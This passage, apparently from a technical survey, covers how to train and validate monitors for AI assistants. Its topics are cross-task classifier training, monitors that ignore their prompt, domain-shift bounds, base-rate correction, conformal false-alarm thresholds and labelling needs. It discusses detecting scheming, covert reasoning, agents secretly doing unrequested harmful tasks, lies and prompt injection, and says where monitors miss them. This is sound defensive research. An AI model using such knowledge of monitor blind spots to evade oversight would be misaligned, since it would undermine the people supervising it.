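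An alarm from a novelty detector is therefore better suited to starting a review than to blocking a reply. A monitor that misses most unfamiliar failures can still help a company discover a new kind of failure that recurs. With both detectors, MOOD's monitor flags 51.4% of scheming conversations, so if its results are independent across conversations, it has a 97% chance of flagging at least one of any five. It flags only 0.7% of false function reports, so it would need about 100 such conversations to have an even chance of flagging at least one, and a reviewer would still have to pick it out from the false alarms.

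## Training one monitor on many classification tasks

In MOOD, training on related kinds of failure improved recall on a new kind more than a novelty detector did. A company can extend this by fine-tuning one language model on several classification questions, each stated in the prompt, so that staff can later ask a new question without collecting labels for it. An airline might train on "Is the customer trying to get into someone else's booking?" and later ask "Does the assistant promise compensation that the rules don't allow?"

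The monitor's score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", as with the generative verifier for logic. Here, though, the correct label depends on the question as well as the transcript, so the same transcript can be labeled "yes" for one question and "no" for another.

### From Llama Guard to general classifiers

Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta built an early form of this in *Llama Guard* (2023). They fine-tuned Llama2-7b on about 10,500 examples, with a list of forbidden categories in every prompt. To train the model to use the list, they removed the category that the conversation violated from some examples and changed the label to "safe".

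Llama Guard did only slightly better on an OpenAI dataset when its prompt listed OpenAI's categories instead of its own. Its area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.837 to 0.847, and adding a few examples per category raised it to 0.872. Llama Guard's original training was more useful as a starting point for further training. After further training on 20% of the Toxic-chat data, it did about as well as plain Llama2-7b trained on all of it.

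Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, trained a model on 102 judging tasks, ranging from translation quality to program bugs, with 5.3 million human judgements. It beat the commercial models they tested on 8 of 12 benchmarks, 11 of which they had left out of training. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes models that reason about whatever policy the operator supplies. Given several policies at once, the larger model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under all of them, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built on. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, so a general monitor is most attractive where labels are scarce.

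### From cyberattack requests to dangerous agents

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, measured how far training on one question helps with another. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters, using LoRA. The model reads a question and a transcript and answers with a single token, 1 or 0, and training takes only that token into account. They used five tasks:

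| Task | Examples | What the monitor should flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | 50,000 | Chats in which the user wants help with an attack |
| Chemical harm | 50,000 | Chats in which the user wants help with chemical weapons |
| Agent actions (ControlArena) | 4,000 | Coding agents that carry out a harmful task nobody requested |
| Covert reasoning | 1,500 | Reasoning about biology that also works on a hidden mathematics problem |
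| Film reviews | 25,000 | Positive reviews |

The agent transcripts come from four environments. Martin and Roger trained on two and tested on the other two, so even direct training on agent actions had to carry over to new environments. They compared it with training on cyber harm alone. If A is the AUROC on the agent test, the share of the direct gain that the cyber training recovered is

(A_cyber − A_untrained) / (A_direct − A_untrained),

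and it came to 75%. For instance, if the untrained model scored 0.70 and direct training raised this to 0.90, cyber training would have reached 0.85 without a single agent transcript.

The cyber training set was probably much larger than the agent set. In the paper's other experiments, the cyber set has 42,000 examples and the agent set has 3,000. If those sizes apply here, each agent transcript helped far more than each cyber chat, and an operator who can label a few thousand direct examples should still do so. However, Martin and Roger chose the learning rate that worked best for direct training, so a rate chosen for cyber training might have recovered more than 75%.

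Related data also helped when direct examples were available. Martin and Roger kept the agent examples fixed and added more and more cyber chats, each with the cyber question in its prompt. Results on agent actions and covert reasoning were still improving at 14 cyber chats per agent transcript, although the monitor was by then seeing mostly cyber chats. For covert reasoning they used a measure that averages recall r over low false-positive rates φ,

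logAUC = (1 / ln 100) ∫ r(φ) dφ/φ, taken from φ = 0.001 to φ = 0.1.

This metric gives false positive rates from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as those from 1% to 10%, so it suits an operator with a strict limit on alarms better than AUROC does.

Training on film reviews worked surprisingly well for detecting covert reasoning, which does not fit the idea that only related tasks help. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's poorly calibrated scores on that task, but calibration alone cannot change a measure that depends only on ranking, unless many scores are tied. Practice on any yes-or-no task may also help a model express its judgement in one token. In a preliminary test, GPT-OSS-20B, which normally reasons before it answers, performed close to chance or worse when forced to answer immediately, and one-token training improved its performance.

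### Better answers after reasoning

The training also helped when the monitor reasoned before answering, though it had not done so in training. After one-token training on cyber harm alone, Qwen3-8B's AUROC in reasoning mode rose from 0.84 to 0.94, apparently on the agent transcripts. This gain is unlikely to come from better use of the answer token, because in reasoning mode the model writes out its reasoning and then a score from 0 to 100.

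To find the source of such gains, Martin and Roger ran the monitor eight times on each transcript. Before classification training, it detected the agent's unrequested task in only some runs. After training, it detected the task in nearly all of them and gave it a higher score. Scores for harmless transcripts also rose slightly but stayed well below their cut-off of 50.

A test with summaries measured whether a model noticed an action separately from how it judged the action. The model trained on cyber harm mentioned the unrequested task about as often as the untrained model did, but more often described it as suspicious. Training on agent transcripts increased both rates. At least in summaries, then, the cyber training mainly carried over as harsher judgement of actions the model already noticed.

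Reasoning can also partly replace human labels. The researchers had the model label the agent transcripts in reasoning mode, trained it to give those labels in one token, and repeated the cycle five times. The resulting model did almost as well as one trained on the true labels. However, the model already did much better on this task when it reasoned than when it answered immediately. A model that reasoned badly would be training on its own mistakes.

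### When the monitor ignores the question

If every training example includes the question "Is this a cyberattack?", a monitor can fit the data equally well by using the question or by ignoring it and flagging harmful chats. As with any shortcut, a random test split won't show which it learned. Martin and Roger found two ways this went wrong.

In one failure, called overflowing, the monitor applied a broader rule than the prompt stated. After training on a question about cyberattacks, it also flagged chats about chemical weapons and misinformation, although the prompt still asked only about cyberattacks. In the other failure, called sticking, the monitor kept answering the old question. When the prompt instead asked "Is the user French?" about chats like those in training, the monitor still answered yes for the harmful ones, although it had answered the new question correctly before training.

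General tests of ability would not have revealed this. Qwen3-8B scored 0.854 on an instruction-following benchmark before training on 42,000 cyber chats and 0.856 after.

Sticking did not undermine the agent experiments because agent transcripts look different from the cyber chats. An airline would be at greater risk because it would ask each new question about the same kind of customer conversation. Training on several tasks does not necessarily solve the problem. In Martin and Roger's mixed training, each question came with its own kind of transcript, so a monitor could infer the question from the transcript without using the prompt.

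Similar signs had appeared in other fine-tuned judges. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested a judge called Auto-J on question answering. Its accuracy was 58.3% with a prompt about factual errors and 59.6% with its usual, general prompt. They conclude that the specific prompt had no effect because the judge had lost its general ability to follow instructions. But when Auto-J had to pick the safer of two answers, a prompt about safety raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

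Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, used a more direct test. They took conversations that broke a rule in the prompt, deleted only that rule, and counted how often the verdict changed to "safe", as it should. The verdict changed in 64% of cases for the general model Qwen3-4B, 82% when that model reasoned first, and only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a guard model fine-tuned to apply custom policies. They suggest that fine-tuning weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. The models also differ in size and in how well they detect violations, so comparing DynaGuard with its own base model would be better evidence.

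One remedy is to pair the same content with different questions, as Inan and colleagues did when they removed a category and changed the label. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, extends this to text and images. Its developers narrow a rule, broaden it or add an exemption, then relabel the content, so a model cannot predict the answer from the content or a memorised category alone. SingGuard reached 74.2% accuracy under changing policies, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. This comparison reflects all of SingGuard's training, so it does not isolate the effect of the relabelled examples.

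### Instruction training and the order of training

Martin and Roger used a more general remedy, ordinary instruction training, in which a model practises answering all sorts of requests. This largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the trained classification task. Vu and colleagues had included some instruction data for a similar reason. A model that ignored its prompt would do badly on such varied requests. Martin and Roger also had the original Qwen3 models write the answers, so the training probably restored some of the original model's tendency to use the prompt, without teaching the monitor anything new about harm.

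The order matters because training usually averages the loss over all the answer tokens in a batch:

L = (1/N) Σₜ ℓₜ.

Each classification example supplies one token, while the instruction examples averaged about 4,000. In a batch of 64 classification examples, each has a weight of 1/64. In a batch with 63 instruction examples, a single classification example has a weight of about 1/252,000, which is nearly 4,000 times smaller. The whole run included 3,000 classification tokens and about 800 million instruction tokens.

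Shuffling the classification and instruction data together removed much of the benefit of classification training. When all the classification training came first and the instruction training followed, the monitor did about as well as with classification training alone, at all three model sizes. In a separate test on the 8-billion-parameter model, multiplying the classification loss by 125 also preserved more of the benefit.

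The experiment on order used agent transcripts as its classification data, so it shows that the gain from direct training survives instruction training. The gain that carried over from cyber chats might be less durable. A monitor that treats "cyberattack" as "anything harmful" would also flag dangerous agents, so this overflow may account for some of the 75%. Instruction training might remove the overflow and that part of the 75% with it. Instruction data written by other models could also change the monitor more than answers in its own style did.

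### Why related data helped here but not with lies

Hopkins and colleagues found that training their detectors on a mix of more kinds of lie did not help them detect new kinds. Like the other study, theirs used LoRA and one-token answers, so this training method does not by itself prevent transfer. Roger worked on both studies.

The contrast is partly due to how the gain from direct training was measured. Training on other lies recovered about 36% of that gain if the untrained lie detector scored an AUROC of 0.60 on new kinds of lie, and 10% if it scored 0.70. Both shares are far below 75%. These estimates take the trained detectors' AUROC as 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie and 0.725 on new ones. But the 0.95 comes from settings the detector had trained on, whereas Martin and Roger tested even their directly trained monitor in new environments. A harder test reduces the gain from direct training,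 so the share recovered by related data looks larger.

The best-supported explanation is that training on one task helps more with another when the two are similar. Martin and Roger produced the cyber and chemical chats by the same process and in similar numbers, yet the cyber chats helped more with agent actions, so format and quantity cannot explain the difference. The similarity must also be more in meaning than in appearance, because a chat about phishing looks little like a log of an agent's tool calls. The chemical question covers almost any discussion of making or obtaining certain substances, so a monitor can often answer it from the topic. The cyber question requires telling an attacker from a defender who uses the same words, and this practice at judging intent may have helped with agent actions. But neither study measured similarity before training, so an operator could not have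 used it to predict the results.

Label quality may also have contributed. Martin and Roger instructed a model to write cyber chats that were clearly acceptable or clearly not, had Claude Opus 4.5 check them, and kept 46,623 of 53,333. In the lie study, a review changed about a quarter of the labels. Many earlier tests of lie detectors have a related weakness. Cooney and colleagues often could not verify that models trained to lie believed the opposite of what they said, which makes both good and bad results on those models hard to interpret. But the cyber and lie studies also differ in their models, tasks and number of examples, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the labels. Flipping a quarter of the cyber labels and repeating the agent test would roughly show how much such errors matter.

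The remaining possible explanation is that the transcripts lack the evidence a detector needs. A request for an attack appears in the transcript, but whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, which the transcript may not reveal. Martin and Roger removed covert-reasoning cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 could not find the hidden problem even when told what it was. Missing evidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B detected lies almost perfectly with prompting alone. However, it may have drawn on beliefs that another reader of its transcripts would lack. Hopkins and colleagues could test this explanation directly because they recorded each model's answer to the neutral version of the question. If adding that answer to the transcripts made detectors carry over to new kinds of lie, missing evidence would have been a large part of the problem.

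## What can be guaranteed or checked before a detector is moved

Similarity between tasks would be a more useful guide if an operator could measure it before moving a detector. Learning theory provides a way to measure it, as part of an upper bound on how much a detector's error can rise in a new setting.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Suppose an operator picks a detector g from some class, such as all linear probes on one layer of a network. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

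e_new(g) ≤ e_old(g) + ½d + λ.

The errors e_old and e_new are the shares of cases that g gets wrong in each setting, counting misses and false alarms alike. Ordinary testing supplies e_old. The distance d describes how different the two settings look to this class of detectors. Any two detectors in the class disagree on some share of the old cases and some share of the new ones, and d is twice the largest gap between those shares that any pair produces. The last term is

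λ = min [e_old(g′) + e_new(g′)],

the combined error of g*, the single detector that does best across both settings.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. In the new setting, g's error rate is at most g*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than in the old setting. The two can disagree in the old setting only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most e_old(g) + e_old(g*).

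An operator can estimate the distance without labels. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier's average error on the two groups is e, that distance is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it is never wrong. The operator cannot estimate λ in a similar way, because measuring e_new requires the correct answers for the new cases.

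Suppose two retailers use the same assistant, and 10% of its replies at each tell a customer that an item can be returned after 40 days. The first retailer allows returns for 60 days and the second for 30. A detector that sees only the reply must misjudge these replies at one of the retailers, so λ is at least 10%, even if the two sets of replies are identical and d is 0. Showing the detector each retailer's rules would lower λ but raise d, because the inputs would differ.

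The bound is better at explaining why transfer fails than at predicting how badly. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on email filters, reports that a classifier could identify an email's source with 97.7% accuracy. If the two sources were equally large, half the distance between them would be about 0.95, and the bound would allow almost any error. Yet a filter with its threshold set for 1% false alarms on one source of legitimate email wrongly flagged only 2.1% of legitimate email from another.

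The full theorem also adds a term for estimating d from a limited sample. For a linear probe on 4,096 activations, with 100,000 unlabelled conversations from each setting, this term is about 4, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting the term below 0.05 would take about a billion conversations. Even a tight bound on error would not guarantee good recall on rare failures. If 2% of replies are wrong, a detector that never raises an alarm has an error rate of only 2% but misses every wrong reply.

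### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

An operator cannot estimate a detector's accuracy from its scores on new traffic without making assumptions about what changed. Garg and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the same unlabelled data can have different correct labels, and accuracy depends on those labels.

Say an airline's detector used to flag 20% of replies and now flags 50%. In world A, flagged and unflagged replies are each wrong as often as before, so P(z | x) has stayed the same (covariate shift). In world B, the assistant makes more errors of the same kinds, so P(x | z) has stayed the same. In world C, the assistant is no worse, but new vocabulary causes false alarms.

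| | Before | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Replies wrong | 20% | 42.5% | 60% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 96% | 32% |
| Recall | 80% | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 87.5% | 86% | 62% |

The airline cannot tell the three worlds apart if it sees only which replies the detector flags, but it can do so quickly by labeling flagged replies as correct or wrong. Among 20 flagged replies, staff would expect to find about 16 errors in world A, 19 in world B and 6 in world C.

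Methods that estimate accuracy without new labels have to assume one kind of world. Average thresholded confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues, uses labelled old data to find a confidence level t that the detector exceeds as often as it is right:

P_old(confidence > t) = accuracy_old.

The estimated accuracy in the new setting is then P_new(confidence > t). If the detector was right 92% of the time in the old setting and its confidence now exceeds t in 88% of cases, the estimate is 88%. This works only if the relationship between confidence and correctness stays the same. In world C, the new vocabulary could make the detector confidently wrong, and the estimate might stay near 92% while accuracy fell to 62%. The method's errors were much larger on image datasets that contained new subpopulations.

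Another approach gives more weight to the labelled old cases that resemble new ones. It assumes that P(z | x) has not changed, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as common to such estimators. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) instead adds a second, general model, because a classifier's own outputs become less trustworthy when the data shift. An airline could similarly compare its detector with a strong prompted judge. But their agreement measures the detector's accuracy only to the extent that the judge is right, and both may make the same mistakes.

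### Correcting for a new base rate

World B is the easiest to correct for. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5%. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, recall r and the false-positive rate φ have not changed, and the share of flagged cases q reveals the new base rate π′:

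q = rπ′ + φ(1 − π′), so π′ = (q − φ) / (r − φ).

The detector in the earlier base-rate example has r = 90% and φ = 5%. If it flags 6.7% of replies, the formula gives an error rate of (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 2%. Treating the flag rate as the error rate would overstate it more than threefold.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to prompted judges and add a confidence interval, which can be wide when failures are rare. If the airline estimated φ from 300 sound replies, the 2% estimate would have a margin of about 2.8 percentage points, so the data would be consistent with no errors. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take roughly 10,000 labelled sound replies. Labelling more failures would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from φ. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot sample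 to find out which kind of label is worth collecting.

If the detector outputs probabilities, they need correcting too. As *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) notes, the correction follows from Bayes' rule. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

When the base rate of errors falls from 20% to 2%, a reply that the detector rated 80% likely to be wrong has odds of being wrong of 4 × 0.082 = 0.33, or a probability of 25%. This correction doesn't change the ranking or AUROC. But an airline that wants to review replies with at least an even chance of being wrong should now review only those with an uncorrected score above about 92%.

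An operator can also estimate the new base rate from the detector's probabilities. The method in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) corrects every probability using a guess at the new rate, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. It relies on the original probabilities being well calibrated, meaning that replies rated 80% likely to be wrong are wrong 80% of the time.

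All these corrections assume that failures as a group still look the same, and a new failure mix breaks that assumption. In the earlier example of phantom refunds and misquoted fare rules, a reversed mix lowered a detector's recall from 87.5% to 27.5%. If its false-positive rate is 5% and 20% of replies are still wrong, it now flags 9.5% of replies, and the formula, still using the old recall, returns

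(0.095 − 0.05) / (0.875 − 0.05) ≈ 5.5%.

The airline would conclude that errors had fallen by almost three quarters when they had not fallen at all. A detector that classifies failures by type can avoid this mistake, because the method of Lipton and colleagues works with any number of classes and only requires each type to look the same as before. The method still cannot estimate the rate of a type that was absent from the old data.

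### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, for any detector and any distribution of scores. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a conformal method to stop unsafe or incorrect output while a model is still generating it. A second model scores the text after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold.

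To set the threshold, the developer takes n sound outputs and records the most suspicious score that each one reaches. If k of them would set off an alarm at a given threshold, that threshold is acceptable when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest tolerable false-alarm rate. The developer picks the most sensitive acceptable threshold. With 199 sound outputs and a limit of 5%, nine may exceed it.

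The guarantee comes from ranking outputs by their highest scores. If the next sound output comes from the same source as the other 199, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places. It sets off an alarm only if it lands in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. Using one score per output keeps that chance from growing with each step. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per step becomes 40% over ten independent steps.

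The 5% limit holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the threshold from an unlucky set can give a rate above 5%. A stricter guarantee keeps the rate below the limit for 95% of calibration sets. For a 5% limit, the average guarantee requires at least 19 sound outputs and the stricter one at least 59.

In the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, false alarms stayed within the chosen limits on mathematics problems and two collections of harmful text, but recall had no such guarantee. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, the monitor caught 99.5% of harmful outputs in one collection and 32% of harmful conversations in the other when the false-alarm limit was 20%. The scoring model used on the first collection had been trained on data from that collection. A developer can instead use labelled failures to guarantee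 a limit on misses, but a weak detector may then raise many false alarms.

### When calibration data no longer match

The ranking argument holds only if the new output is exchangeable with the calibration outputs, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint distribution. Outputs from a new task usually fail this condition. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a method that certifies the opening part of a solution as free of errors. When the method was calibrated on arithmetic for a 5% risk and then applied to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 14.8% of the certified parts contained an error.

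*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that guarantees degraded substantially even when the model and tasks stayed the same and only the settings for running the model changed.

Gao found a failure of this kind on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the results that an agent's tools return. The probe predicted whether the agent would obey those instructions. Gao set its threshold on 100 sound cases to keep false alarms below 10%, but the probe flagged 14 of 75 sound test cases (18.7%). If both sets had come from the same source, the chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets contained different tasks, so a threshold can fail even when the agent and the attack stay the same. Dubey's agent monitor failed more severely, flagging 75% of healthy runs after a change of model.

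A conformal method gives no automatic warning when its guarantee stops holding, but its outputs can show signs of the failure. Some conformal classifiers return the set of all labels they cannot rule out. With a 10% limit on errors, such a classifier should return an empty set at most 10% of the time on data that matches its calibration data. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports 12 tests in which a classifier was moved between datasets, and in every test 96–100% of the sets were empty. An operator would notice this immediately, without any labels.

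Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built a test for subtler changes. It compares each incoming attack prompt with calibration prompts from every known attack method and computes

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as unusual) / (n + 1).

A small p is evidence against that method. For each known method, the test averages −log p over the last ten prompts. It then takes the lowest of these averages, which is high only when no known method fits, and raises an alarm after three high results in a row. This version detected 45.8% of unseen attack methods, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole history detected 64.8%. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the calibration still holds.

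Once calibration has lapsed, the operator has to set the threshold again with new data, as after a model update.

### How many labelled cases are enough

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on n sound cases. If its true false-positive rate were φ, the chance of this would be (1 − φ)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

φ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

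Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 sound cases with no alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. One false alarm raises the upper limit on the rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of sound cases, so showing that it is below 1% would then take about 470.

A good detector can easily fail a test this small. If its true alarm rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of raising no alarms in 300 cases. A test that allows up to 12 alarms in 1,950 cases supports the same claim, and the detector would pass it about 80% of the time.

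The same arithmetic applies to recall, separately for each type of failure. If a detector catches all n examples of a type, its recall on that type is at least about 1 − 3/n. Establishing 90% recall takes 29 examples with no misses or 46 with one miss, and establishing 99% takes 299 with no misses. If one reply in 50 is wrong and one wrong reply in 20 misquotes a fare rule, staff would have to read about 29,000 random replies to find 29 misquoted rules. Collecting examples from the detector's own alarms would be quicker, but they can't be used to measure recall because they exclude the errors it missed. The airline could search for misquoted rules another way, such as by comparing every quoted fare rule with the rulebook. It could also plant errors, though these may be easier to detect than natural ones.

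These figures assume independent cases. If a detector tends to flag either all ten replies in a conversation or none, 300 replies from 30 conversations count as only about 30 cases, and the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is nearly 10% instead of 1%. Gao therefore counts alarms per task. In a test with agents that operate customer-management software, the calibration data covered 23 independent sound tasks, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit at 95% confidence, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

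### What to hold out

A large test set can still mislead if its cases are unlike those the detector will meet after the move. Before moving a detector, developers should test it on whole groups of cases withheld from training, threshold setting and every other design decision, then compare the results with those on a random split.

| What the test withholds | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| All runs of certain tasks, with near-duplicates | Memorised cases, or a habit of recognising hard tasks |
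| One whole type of failure | Recognition of familiar failures only |
| One whole domain, such as retail | Reliance on vocabulary, tools or the domain's usual failure mix |
| One monitored model | Reliance on that model's style, identity or activations |
| The most recent months | Drift in requests, base rate or failure mix |
| Inputs longer than any in training | Diluted signals, or false alarms that build up with length |

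Overlap between training and test sets is easy to miss. In one published dataset of refused requests, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. Testing the detector separately on the other 762 was necessary to rule out the overlap as the source of its good result, and it did about as well on them.

A test that withholds a failure type from training also needs correct cases that resemble that failure, such as the honest reports of failed function calls that MOOD lacked. To test the detector over time, an airline might train it on conversations through June, set the threshold on those from July and August, and test on those from September onward. A random split could put cases from the same outage or fare change in both the training and test sets.

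A withheld group can also be too small to test. Advani left telecom out of the main results on new domains because it had only 15 false successes. Even a detector that caught all 15 would have shown only that its recall on telecom was at least 82%. Advani also checked whether a detector had simply learned the list of phrases that defined false successes. Hiding the 30 words that did most to trigger the label lowered AUROC by 0.001.

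Withholding one group at a time can still be too easy a test, because moving a detector often changes several things at once. An operator about to adopt a new model for a new product should withhold a model and a domain together.

Each split should also include simple baselines: the length of the reply, the type of task, a word-count classifier, the monitored model's own confidence and a prompted judge. Dubanowska and colleagues showed that a rule based only on the task type nearly matched the best detectors on RAGTruth. A length rule worked for airline tasks but not for retail. The baselines should have the same information as the detector at the same moment, and should be compared with it at the threshold the operator intends to use. On AgentDojo, Gao compared a predictor based on the visible text with one that also used the agent's activations. Both caught the same cases at the threshold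 meant for 10% false alarms.

To avoid biasing the test, Gao fixes the features, model and threshold beforehand, runs the test once and keeps crashed runs in the record. Someone who adjusts a detector after seeing its results on a withheld group has used that group as training data and needs a new one for testing.

The last check is a silent trial, in which the detector scores live traffic without acting on it and staff label a sample. The sample needs to include unflagged replies as well as flagged ones. Suppose the detector flags 670 of 10,000 replies, and 180 of those are wrong. If staff read a random 300 of the 9,330 unflagged replies and find no errors, up to 1% of the unflagged replies, or about 93, could still be wrong, and recall could be as low as 180/273, or 66%. Finding no errors in 3,000 would raise that lower limit to about 95%. If most misses score just below the threshold,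 sampling more heavily there and weighting the results to match can narrow the range with fewer labels. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, where a new kind of failure could go unnoticed.
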